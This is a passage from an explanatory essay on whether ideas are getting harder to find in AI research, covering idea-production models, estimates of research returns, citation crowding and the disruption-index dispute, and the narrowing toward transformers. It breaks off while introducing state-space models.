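The best example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the computer chip. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a steady growth rate of 35% a year. Over the same period, research effort at about 40 chip companies and equipment makers rose 18-fold. Since 18 times the effort produced the same growth rate, research productivity must have fallen 18-fold.

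An earlier version of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), gives the details for chips and several other areas.

| Area | Period | Measure of progress | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1971–2014 | Growth in transistors per chip | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn (seed research) | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Wheat (seed research) | 1969–2009 | Growth in yield | 6-fold | 12-fold |
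| New drugs | 1970–2014 | Number approved in the US | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Breast cancer (clinical trials) | 1975–2006 | Years of life saved | 16-fold | 23-fold |
| US economy | 1930s to 2000–2014 | Growth in total factor productivity | 23-fold | 41-fold |

Total factor productivity is the part of economic output that the amounts of labor and capital don't explain. Across the whole economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

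The pattern has exceptions. Research productivity for cotton rose slightly if one also counts research on pesticides and herbicides. For cancer it rose until the mid-1980s and then began to fall, so ideas can get easier to find for a while before they get harder. AI could go through such a phase too.

### How progress can stay steady while ideas get harder

Economists describe the search for ideas with an equation that goes back to work by Charles Jones in 1995:

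(1/A) × dA/dt = θ S^λ A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of a technology. For AI, it could be the inverse of the compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance. The left side is the growth rate of A, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

S is research effort, and its exponent λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) conservatively estimates that 100 times the research effort for a year would make progress only about 30 times as fast. If duplication explained the whole shortfall, λ would be about 0.74.

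The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the technology improves. If β is zero, they don't get harder to find. If β is one and research effort stays constant, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles.

Suppose first that research effort stays constant. Solving the equation gives a growth rate after t years of

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t),

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. For any positive β, growth slows down indefinitely but never quite stops.

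Now suppose that research effort grows at a steady rate n. The growth rate g stays constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. Since S^λ grows at the rate λn and A^β at the rate βg, this requires

g = λn/β.

Growth settles at this value. If growth is above it, ideas get harder to find faster than added research effort can offset, so growth slows. If growth is below it, the added effort more than offsets the added difficulty, so growth speeds up.

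The table compares the two cases for λ = β = 1, a starting growth rate of 20% and a starting team of 100 researchers. The rates are continuously compounded.

| Year | Growth rate, constant team | Efficiency, constant team | Size of growing team | Growth rate, growing team | Efficiency, growing team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1 | 100 | 20% | 1 |
| 5 | 10% | 2 | 272 | 20% | 2.7 |
| 10 | 6.7% | 3 | 739 | 20% | 7.4 |
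| 20 | 4% | 5 | 5,460 | 20% | 55 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the growing team's results alone would not show a slowdown. That team's research productivity falls 55-fold, compared with fivefold for the team of constant size, because it finds more of the ideas and is left with harder ones.

The same thing happened with chips. Research productivity fell faster for chips than for the whole economy, but Bloom and colleagues estimate that a given percentage improvement in technology reduces it far less for chips (a β of 0.2) than for the economy (a β of more than 3). Chip research productivity fell so fast because companies expanded the research so much, not because chip ideas were unusually scarce.

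Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress, argues in *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* that many people have misread the paper on this point. He concludes that the pace of progress depends on the balance between how hard ideas are to find and how good people are at finding them. Growth sped up over the centuries because more people were looking for ideas and had better tools. If difficulty alone mattered, progress should have been fastest in prehistory, before anyone had found the easy ideas.

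This is right, but it makes steady progress depend on inputs that keep growing. If a company with 5,000 employees kept multiplying its headcount by 2.5 each year, roughly as OpenAI and Anthropic did from 2022 to 2024, its headcount would exceed the world's population within 16 years. Long before that, it would have to find another source of research effort or accept slower progress.

### Is research productivity a fair measure?

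*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) finds at least five measures of research productivity in the literature, and they don't rise and fall together. An OECD account also treats the choice of measure as central to the dispute. In a short comment, *Should-Read*, DeLong (2017) asked why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

Crawford illustrates the problem with a sales team in which each person sells $1 million worth of goods a year. If the team doubles every year, from five people to ten and so on, sales also double, so they grow by 100% a year. Dividing that constant growth rate by the size of the team would suggest that salespeople become half as productive every year, though each still sells $1 million.

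Ideas can seem to be getting harder to find when progress is measured in percentage gains, but easier when it is measured in absolute gains. The number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold from 1971 to 2014, and an effective researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors a year as one in 1971. In the model, constant research effort brings smaller percentage gains over time whenever β is above zero, but smaller absolute gains only when β is above one. Chips have a β of 0.2, so they got harder to improve in percentage terms and easier in absolute terms.

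Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. But measuring progress as percentage growth doesn't explain all their results. For corn, they estimate a β of about 7, so even the absolute gains per researcher shrank. In medicine, they counted drugs and years of life instead of percentages, and nine times the research effort still produced less than twice as many new drugs.

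Percentage growth is also the more useful benchmark for AI. In Ho and colleagues' capability index, each gain of a given size requires multiplying compute or efficiency by the same factor. If efficiency rose by only the same absolute amount each year, capability would improve more and more slowly.

Another objection is that the economists may have miscounted the researchers. Their estimated fall for chips ranges from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how they count research at companies that also make other things. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold fall, because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971 and grew much larger afterward.

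Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, went further and tested whether the data for the US economy show that research effort affects growth at all. They could not rule out a λ of zero. Research effort and productivity both rose fairly steadily, with a correlation of 0.974, so it is hard to separate the effect of more researchers from the effect of harder ideas. By their rule of thumb, 66 yearly observations are worth only

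66 × (1 − 0.974²) ≈ 3

independent ones for estimating λ and β separately.

This weakens the paper's exact figures more than its main conclusion. Erdil and colleagues accept that the same data show ideas getting harder to find if λ is well above zero, and hardly anyone believes that research has no effect on technology. Bloom and colleagues point out that research productivity would still have fallen if effort had grown only half as fast as they estimate.

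Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity fell 41-fold across the whole economy. Because that figure includes new technologies, they argue that the decline is not confined to individual technologies that are eventually replaced, as steam was by electric power. They admit that the search for new technologies could be as productive as ever if all the extra researchers went into improving existing ones, but they think this is unlikely for an economy. It may be more likely for AI, where the number of people looking for a replacement for the transformer could have grown much less than the field.

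### Estimates for AI

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) concludes that ideas probably get harder to find in AI, as they do in other fields, but that it is unclear whether the slowdown has begun. Researchers usually measure this by estimating the returns to research effort, the ratio λ/β. A ratio of 1.5 means that, once growth is steady, efficiency doubles 1.5 times for every doubling of research effort.

Besiroglu, Erdil and Ho estimated the ratio for two subfields of machine learning, computer vision and reinforcement learning, and for three other kinds of software.

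| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of λ/β | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic-problem (SAT) solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer chess | 2013–2024 | About 15 months | 0.8 | About 0.6 to 1.1 |

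For reinforcement learning, efficiency here means how little practice a program needs to learn a task. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under a set of constraints. The range for chess is calculated from the standard error of 0.15.

The first four estimates rest on very little data. For each field, the team had only the total improvement over the period and the number of people who published on the subject. They started with possible ratios from about 0.03 to 37 and calculated how far this one observation narrowed that range. Their method also required β to be positive, so it assumed that ideas get harder to find and estimated only how quickly.

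Even that remains very uncertain. The central estimate of β for computer vision is about 1, with a 90% range from 0.2 to 4. Suppose the number of vision researchers had stopped growing when efficiency was doubling every nine months. According to the equation for constant effort, five years later a doubling would take about four years if β were 1, 18 months if it were 0.2, and 15 years if it were 4.

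The chess estimate is much better. It uses 255 measurements of Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers test proposed changes on a shared public platform. The number of tests per day is the measure of research effort. β is 0.48 with a standard error of 0.07, which is good evidence that percentage gains got harder to find. But because β is below one, constant effort would still have produced growing absolute gains.

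Chess also shows that a popular shortcut, dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort, can mislead. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its testing grew 23%, which gives a ratio of 2.4, about three times the better estimate. The shortcut works well when both rates have been steady for a long time, but Stockfish's rates had not been steady.

Newer work on language models still relies on this shortcut, for lack of better data. Cunningham and colleagues (2026) explain how to apply it when research has several inputs: average the inputs' growth rates, weighting each by its share of spending. They also collect estimates of these growth rates and shares, including that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.

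These figures allow a rough calculation. With a weight of one third on staff, again growing 2.5-fold, and two thirds on chips, research effort grows by

⅓ ln 2.5 + ⅔ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.1

on a logarithmic scale, or about threefold a year. The ratio then depends on which of the estimates of algorithmic progress one uses.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
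| Pretraining, small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, older estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The highest ratio is more than five times the lowest, even before allowing for error in the growth of research effort. All the ratios could be too high, because compute and software improved together. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that gains that were only possible with extra compute may therefore be mistaken for the product of research. The transformer's growing advantage over older networks is one example. Existing estimates also cover only training efficiency, not improvements that make a finished model cheaper to run.

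### Why research effort is hard to measure

The largest problem is deciding what to count as research input. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) found that AI publications and patents double about every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. If efficiency also doubled every two years, λ/β would be 1 with computing as the input and 5 with publications. Neither measure is clearly the right choice, because AI research needs both people and experiments.

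Bloom and colleagues' method would combine compute and researchers by converting all spending into a number of researchers. At $100,000 per researcher, OpenAI's $5 billion of R&D compute in 2024 would count as 50,000 researchers. That is a reasonable way to measure cost, but it is hard to believe that the chips contributed as many ideas as 50,000 people would have.

It is also unclear whose work to count. Counting only the frontier laboratories, which grew faster than the field, makes research look less productive. Counting every AI author still leaves out chip designers and the programmers of free software that AI researchers use. Bloom and colleagues had the same problem when they considered studying the falling price of light. They didn't know how to add up the research behind generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all made light cheaper.

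AI companies could supply some of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much compute the companies use to run AI models as research assistants, an input that barely existed a few years ago. They ask companies to publish that figure, along with separate counts of researchers and engineers.

Better records wouldn't show how much research effort speeds up progress, because rapid progress also makes a field look promising and so attracts more researchers and investors. Erdil and colleagues looked for a way to separate the two effects in their chess data and didn't find one.

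A headcount also doesn't measure what the researchers work on. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* that the difficulty of finding new ideas, which growth models treat as a property of the ideas themselves, may also depend on how many different ideas a field is exploring.

### Waiting for ideas and developing them

The idea-production model describes the time between new ideas. If a typical idea raises efficiency by 10%, then at 20% efficiency growth a year, one arrives about every six months. At 4%, the rate the constant team reached after 20 years, one arrives every two and a half years. The model doesn't include the time a laboratory then takes to test an idea and put it into a product.

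Ideas could therefore be getting harder to find even as companies put each one to use faster. DeepSeek and Meta typically adopted their own techniques within months, but that doesn't show how much research the techniques required. A fall in research productivity also isn't evidence that development takes long.

Some of the historical data don't separate finding new ideas from bringing them to market. An invention adds to a country's productivity only after people start using it, and Crawford notes that trouble anywhere on the way to market would look like a fall in research productivity. The 41-fold fall for the US economy may therefore partly reflect slower development and diffusion. Estimates for AI should be less affected, because researchers can measure efficiency as soon as a model is trained.

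The model is least useful for predicting the wait for a new paradigm. It represents progress as a flow of many ideas, but Stockfish's efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers began using a small neural network to judge positions. Erdil and colleagues chose a version of the model that allows sudden jumps, but jumps that large were still uncommon in their simulations. The steady improvements before 2020 also gave little reason to expect one. A successor to the transformer would probably be a similar jump, and it could also make ideas easier to find for a while, as seems to have happened in cancer research before the mid-1980s.

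## Do larger research fields do more incremental work?

A larger field has more people who might think of something new. But it also produces more papers, and nobody can read 100,000 a year. If readers cope by favoring work that resembles what they already know, good but unfamiliar ideas could go unnoticed for years and so take longer to develop, even in a field with plenty of money.

### What happens to citations as a field grows

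Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, looked for signs that larger fields do more incremental work in 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers published between 1960 and 2014. The papers cover 241 subjects, and artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest. Chu and Evans compared subjects of different sizes and followed individual subjects as they grew.

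The Gini coefficient measures how unequally papers share citations. It runs from 0, if every paper gets the same number, to almost 1, if one paper gets them all. In the largest fields it is around 0.5, about the level of income inequality in the most unequal countries. As electrical and electronic engineering grew, a larger share of its citations went to its most-cited papers.

| Papers published per year | Citations to the top 0.1% of papers | Citations to the top 1% | Citations to the bottom 50% |
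|---|---|---|---|
| About 10,000 | 1.5% | 8.6% | 43.7% |
| 50,000 | 3.5% | 11.9% | Just over 20% |
| 100,000 | 5.7% | 16.7% | Just over 20% |

They then measured turnover among each field's 50 most-cited papers by calculating how closely one year's ranking matched the next year's, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The score was 0.25 in a field with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In fields that large, the most-cited papers get as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1% get about 17% fewer.

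Chance could explain part of the difference in turnover between small and large fields. Suppose the papers near the bottom of a small field's top 50 each average ten citations a year. Their yearly counts would typically vary by about three (the square root of ten), or 30%, which is enough to reshuffle the list. If a paper in a large field averages 1,000 citations, its count would typically vary by about 32, or 3%. The large field's ranking would therefore look more stable even if its readers were just as open to new work.

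A new paper's chance of ever joining the top 0.1% also falls as its field grows, but the few that succeed get there faster. Chu and Evans estimate that successful papers published in 1980 took a median of nine years to reach the top in a field with 1,000 papers a year, and less than a year in a field with 100,000. So a field can take up some new ideas quickly and still rarely replace its central ones. Meta's quick adoption of grouped-query attention therefore doesn't show that AI is generally open to unfamiliar ideas.

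### Why readers might miss a new idea

Chu and Evans propose two explanations. The first is that overloaded reviewers and readers stop judging each paper on its merits and instead classify it by how it relates to famous ones. Authors respond by presenting their work as an extension of a well-known paper and avoiding ideas that don't fit.

The second is that new ideas interfere with each other's spread. Chu and Evans compare a field to a sandpile. If grains fall one at a time, a single grain can sometimes set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if they fall fast, many small avalanches interfere and none gets far. An idea normally spreads when its first readers cite it and their readers then look it up. When too many papers arrive at once, that process can stop before most of the field has heard of the idea.

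Established researchers also cite differently as their field grows, which suggests that crowding affects them as well as newcomers. In electrical engineering, when the field is ten times larger, a citation by the same author is about two percentage points more likely to go to a top-0.1% paper. This fits the first explanation, though an author who cites a famous paper may also have read many obscure ones.

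A harder problem is that fields usually get larger as they get older. A young field may try many approaches, find a good one and grow because of it. That approach's success would then explain both the growth and the concentrated citations. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, admit that they can't rule this out directly. After they adjust for time and for lasting differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in papers raises the year-to-year match of the top 50 by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of aging. Going from 1,000 papers to 100,000 would add 0.18, little more than a third of the 0.49 difference in the simple comparison.

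A field can progress even while its most-cited papers stay the same. A 1976 article describing a way to measure small amounts of protein has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982. As Chu and Evans point out, few people would call the field stagnant over that period.

### Counting disruptive papers

Chu and Evans also used a measure of how far a paper replaces earlier work, known as the disruption index or CD index. For a given paper, it is

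D = (F − B) / (F + B + R),

where F is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. If later authors cite the new paper and ignore what it was built on, D is close to 1. If they keep citing both, it is close to −1.

The share of disruptive papers falls steeply with field size. The counts below are simply the shares multiplied by the number of papers.

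| Papers per year | Share with D above 0 | Share that are highly disruptive | Number that are highly disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

In larger fields, a larger share of the work is incremental, but these fields still produce more disruptive papers. A field with a hundred times as many papers has about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, meaning papers with disruption scores in the top 5% of all papers. If these counts are a fair guide, growth still shortens the wait for new ideas, though by much less than the number of papers would suggest. The greater risk is that growth lengthens development time, because a reader has to find the 600 highly disruptive papers among 100,000.

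Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) used the same index to study teams in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*. They found that smaller teams tended to produce more disruptive work, while larger teams more often developed existing ideas. A large field can still consist of small teams. AlexNet's paper had three authors and the transformer's had eight, so a big laboratory that lets small groups choose their own projects might avoid some of the shift toward incremental work.

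### Is the index reliable?

The best-known result from the index is now in dispute. Park, Leahey and Funk analyzed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents and reported in 2023 that disruptiveness had fallen steeply since the middle of the 20th century. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, traced most of the fall to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, B and R are both zero, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. About 970,000 papers in the original data scored exactly 1, but a bug in the plotting software had hidden them from the charts. Holst and colleagues checked 100 papers with no listed references in a similar database, and 93 did have references in the original document. Such errors are more common among older papers, which makes past research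 look more disruptive than it was.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that a fifth of their critics' sample isn't research. That fifth includes millions of editorials and obituaries, and some Dr. Seuss books, none of which would be expected to cite anything. When they ran the critics' statistical model on the original data, disruptiveness still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, roughly the gap between an average paper and one that won a Nobel Prize.

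The two sides disagree less than their press releases suggest. In Holst and colleagues' regressions, allowing for papers without references shrinks the decline from about 0.20 to 0.04. By the time *Nature* published their critique in August 2026, its title had become more cautious, saying that data errors "can partially drive" the decline, according to VUB, the Brussels university where Holst works. Some decline seems to be real, but its size is uncertain by at least a factor of two.

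Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, showed that longer reference lists can also lower a paper's D without any change in its originality. Suppose 40 later papers cite only the new paper, 30 cite both it and its references, and 30 cite only the references. D is then 0.1. If ten of the first 40 had longer reference lists that included one of the older papers, D would drop to −0.1. Bentley, Borycz and colleagues (2023), in *Is disruption decreasing, or is it accelerating?*, adjusted for the growth of publishing and found that disruption had stayed close to neutral for fifty years and risen slightly since 2000.

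Researchers also disagree about what the index measures. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) concluded in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that it shows whether a paper displaces its own most-cited reference, as light bulbs displaced candles. An idea that opens up a new subject without replacing anything could therefore get a low score. Wu also led the team-size study and supplied the scores that Chu and Evans used.

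These problems weaken the evidence from the table of disruptive papers above, since large fields mostly come from recent years, when reference lists are long. Petersen and colleagues also report discrepancies in the link between disruption and team size. Chu and Evans's results on the inequality and turnover of citations don't use the disruption index, so they are the better evidence that large fields concentrate on established work.

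### Does this apply to AI?

There is little direct evidence on AI. Chu and Evans's data include AI but end in 2014, two years after AlexNet. Holst and colleagues tested 1.7 million computer science papers from 1970 to 2010 and found that the decline in disruptiveness disappeared once they removed the papers that scored exactly 1. Park and colleagues, on the other side of the dispute, cite studies in which disruptiveness has been rising in young or fast-moving fields such as AI. Neither side therefore offers good evidence that AI papers have become less disruptive. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (2024) applies the disruption index to papers from AI conferences, but it compares universities with companies and doesn't test the effect of field size.

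A better test would compare subfields of machine learning in the same year, some with a few hundred papers and others with tens of thousands. Because the papers would be equally recent, the length of reference lists would matter less. Researchers would still have to account for the fact that some subfields may be large because their central ideas are unusually good.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that Chu and Evans's findings apply to AI. They say the field has herded around popular ideas throughout its history and explored unfashionable ones too little. Their main example is the decades-long neglect of neural networks. It is a good example of herding, but the field was tiny by today's standards for most of that time, so crowding can't be the main explanation. Scarce funding and slow computers also held neural networks back. Growth since then may even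 have helped unpopular approaches survive, because the 1% of researchers who might pursue one are now enough people to sustain it, rather than the two there would be in a field of 200.

AI has certainly become crowded. Stanford HAI's count of 258,000 AI publications in 2024 is well beyond the 100,000 papers a year that Chu and Evans treated as a very large field, although the two counts use different definitions. The growth has also overwhelmed arXiv, the free archive where AI researchers commonly post their papers before formal publication. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, gives its monthly submissions in all subjects:

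| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

Submissions in arXiv's AI category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026, while other categories roughly doubled, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. On October 1, arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, including rejected ones. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap and partly blames AI tools, which let people write papers much faster. arXiv's volunteer moderators are seeing more "thin" papers and more "salami" papers, which split one project into several publications. The cap hasn't reduced the total so far. arXiv received about 42,000 new papers in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

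By Chu and Evans's more cautious estimate, a sixfold increase in papers would raise the year-to-year match of a field's top 50 by

0.09 × log₁₀ 6 ≈ 0.07,

about as much as 12 years of aging. That is a noticeable change but hardly a frozen field. The estimate also comes from papers that people wrote. If AI tools now produce much of the increase, readers have more to sort through without a matching increase in researchers or ideas, and the effect could be worse. On the other hand, readers can also use AI tools to search and summarize, which may ease the overload.

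Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to how much time volunteer moderators have. She argues that someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now get from a question to a result in days. A cap on papers is a crude remedy for crowding because it treats a prolific author's best paper the same as anyone else's least substantial one. Chu and Evans themselves warn that limiting the number of papers without changing other incentives could make researchers drop their riskier ideas first.

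### Do benchmarks and open code make AI an exception?

An unfamiliar idea has a better chance if readers can check it easily. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), a blog post about Chu and Evans's study, calls their hypothesis very plausible but makes an exception for tools that a single researcher or small lab can validate, such as CRISPR gene editing and deep learning. It argues that new theories and paradigms have a much harder time in large fields.

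Benchmarks and open code give AI two advantages in dealing with the overload that Chu and Evans describe. A benchmark (a standard test with a score) lets a busy reader see that a method works before understanding why. In 2012, AlexNet beat established image-recognition methods on such a test so clearly that skeptics couldn't easily dismiss it. Open code lets the reader run a method on a different problem the same day. These advantages may explain why component techniques can spread quickly in such a crowded field. Many of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue were also cheap to test on a small scale.

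Deep learning spread quickly only after it could outperform rival methods. For most of the four decades between backpropagation and AlexNet, a benchmark would have correctly ranked neural networks below their rivals, but that ranking would have been little help to researchers deciding which approach to develop.

Benchmarks can therefore favor ideas that raise scores immediately. Suppose an established method scores 80 on some test and improves by two points a year, while a new one scores 60 and improves by six. The new method catches up after five years. If reviewers accept only papers that beat the best existing score, they will reject the new method throughout that time. The delay could be much longer in practice, because methods improve when people work on them, and few people will work on a method they can't publish.

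Other sciences offer some indirect evidence of such a bias. The University of Chicago describes a study in which scientists who used AI tools moved toward subjects with abundant data and clear benchmarks. AI adoption shrank the range of research topics by 4.63%. The study covers scientists who use AI rather than people who invent AI methods, and they may have moved to data-rich subjects only because the tools are most useful there. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that researchers converge on topics where progress can be measured.

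Researchers could reduce the bias by testing a new method at several sizes and reporting how quickly its error falls as compute grows, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the transformer and the LSTM. Reviewers could then see whether a method that starts behind improves faster. Such tests wouldn't help an idea that shows no promise until it is tried at a scale nobody will fund.

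## Has AI research narrowed to scaled transformers?

Almost every frontier model is wholly or mostly a transformer. Critics say AI has become a monoculture, with most of its people, money and compute devoted to one approach. Research can be more varied than the products it leads to, so several teams have tried to measure the range of research directly.

### Measurements up to 2021

In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020) identified roughly 100,000 AI papers among 1.84 million on arXiv. They used a statistical model to find topics (groups of words that tend to occur together) and estimate how much of each paper belonged to each one. They dropped vague topics, leaving 557, and then measured diversity in three ways.

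Balance depends only on how evenly papers are spread over topics. One measure of balance is the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of each topic's share of papers. A higher index means more concentration. The index is 0.25 when four topics have 25% of papers each, and 0.52 when one topic has 70% and the other three have 10% each.

The Rao–Stirling index also takes into account how different the topics are:

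D = Σ pᵢpⱼdᵢⱼ, for all i ≠ j

Here pᵢ and pⱼ are the shares of two topics, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them, which is larger if they rarely appear in the same papers. If two topics each have half the papers and are 0.8 apart, D is 0.4. If they are 0.1 apart, D is 0.05, so a field split evenly between two kinds of transformer would score low. The third measure, Weitzman's, adds up distances without weighting topics by popularity, so a few researchers working on rare topics can keep it high.

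By the first two measures, diversity rose steeply after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017. Most versions of Weitzman's measure leveled off too. Diversity stagnated rather than collapsed, even as the number of papers grew very fast.

Klinger and his coauthors also found that, in samples of equal size, papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than other papers. Their comparison of 188 individual organizations is less convincing, because the difference between companies and other organizations is more than twice its standard error in only five of the 18 versions. The same analysis puts MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon, along with Google and Microsoft, among the narrowest organizations relative to how much they publish, so companies may not be the whole explanation.

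*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) covers 494,311 papers from AI journals and conferences between 1990 and 2021. In this data, inequality between topics fell until about 2012 and then rose. That conflicts with the arXiv results, in which diversity was still increasing until 2017, probably because AI researchers were only starting to use arXiv. About 94% of the AI papers in Klinger's data date from after 2012, and each group that joined the archive brought topics that journals had already covered. The journal and conference data are probably the better guide for those years, and they suggest that the field began to narrow around the time of AlexNet.

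Companies became much more important in AI research over the same period. In North America, the share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. At leading conferences, though, only 38% of papers had an industry author in 2020, up from 22% in 2000.

That split has widened. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 and universities one, yet universities wrote 68% of AI publications in 2024. Academics can still propose other approaches, but they depend on companies to test them at scale.

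### Measurements since ChatGPT

*Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) counted keywords in 80,814 papers from five leading conferences. The last two columns below are based on those counts.

| Year | All papers | Papers with a "language model" keyword | Share | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 | Under 4% | About 8,400 |
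| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 8% | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 19% | 16,080 |

Language models came to make up a large part of the field in three years, but the number of papers on other subjects almost doubled. Some of those subjects also grew quickly, such as diffusion models, which went from about 128 papers to 2,101 over the same period.

*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance between the vocabularies of pairs of papers, from 0 (the same words in the same proportions) to 1 (no words in common). The average distance fell almost linearly in computer science from 2015 to 2025, slightly more slowly after 2021, but hardly changed in mathematics and physics. The paper attributes the fall to computer scientists converging on deep learning and generative AI.

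Their data cover all of computer science, so the average would fall as AI's share of papers grew, even if AI itself didn't narrow. If AI grew from 20% to 40% of computer science papers, the chance that two random papers are both about AI would rise from 4% to 16%. Computer scientists also adopted a more uniform format. The share of papers with a "Related Work" section, for example, rose from 32% to 66%. When Bekkerman's team filtered standard phrases out of biomedical papers, most of an apparent decline in diversity disappeared. They didn't report the same correction for computer science.

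*Paper Espresso* (2026) provides some evidence against further narrowing. In its collection of recent AI papers, the entropy of the monthly topic distribution has stayed around 7.9 bits, equivalent to about 240 equally common topics. But that figure counts different names for nearly the same topic as separate topics. When those names are merged, the top five topics cover over 56% of the papers.

These studies all measure subjects or vocabulary, but the complaint that research has narrowed to transformers is about methods. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) reports growth in work on safety, agents and reasoning about several kinds of data, and a researcher can study all three with the same transformer. Counting architectures would be a better test. On the present evidence, research has become more concentrated since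 about 2012, but it is much less uniform than the frontier models are.

### Why researchers converge on one design

The OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?* attributes the narrowing to two processes that reinforce each other. The first is economies of scale. Once many people use a design, others build chips, software and data for it and learn the skills it needs, which makes it more attractive to new users.

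Graphics chips were originally made for video games, but they suit neural networks well. The researcher Sara Hooker calls this a hardware lottery, in which an idea succeeds partly because suitable equipment happens to exist. Transformers then benefited from years of work on software for those chips. Suppose a new design needs 20% less computation than a transformer, but its software keeps the chips only half as busy. Training then takes 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times as long, and a laboratory could easily conclude that the design is worse.

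Inventors of rival designs have adapted them to AI chips, which do matrix multiplication fastest. In 2024, Mamba's creators, Albert Gu and Tri Dao, reworked it so that most of its computation became matrix multiplication. That made Mamba more practical, but researchers whose ideas can't be reworked this way have a much harder time.

The other process in the OECD essay is a collective choice problem. A company that keeps developing a second-best approach pays the full cost, while its rivals share the benefit if the approach later succeeds. Researchers competing for the best benchmark score have a similar reason to improve the leading approach.

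Hiring and funding then follow the dominant approach. Students learn the methods employers want, and most of the experienced people available to hire know that approach. Some researchers leave it because it is crowded. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) describes Louis Castricato, who had studied language models for eight years and said that only applications were left to work on in that field. He quit his studies at Brown University and founded a company to build world models, systems that learn how an environment changes.

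### The main alternatives

Developers have already combined parts of several neglected approaches with language models.

| Approach | What language model developers have absorbed | What remains outside |
|---|---|---|
| State-space models and linear attention | Layers that alternate with ordinary attention | Frontier models without any attention |
| Joint-embedding world models | Little so far | Planning with predicted outcomes |
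| Continual reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning before release | Learning that continues during use |
| Neurosymbolic systems | Proof checkers and search programs | Systems that reason mainly with explicit rules |

**State-space models** such as Mamba update their fixed-size summary, h, with each new token x:

hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ

yₜ = Chₜ

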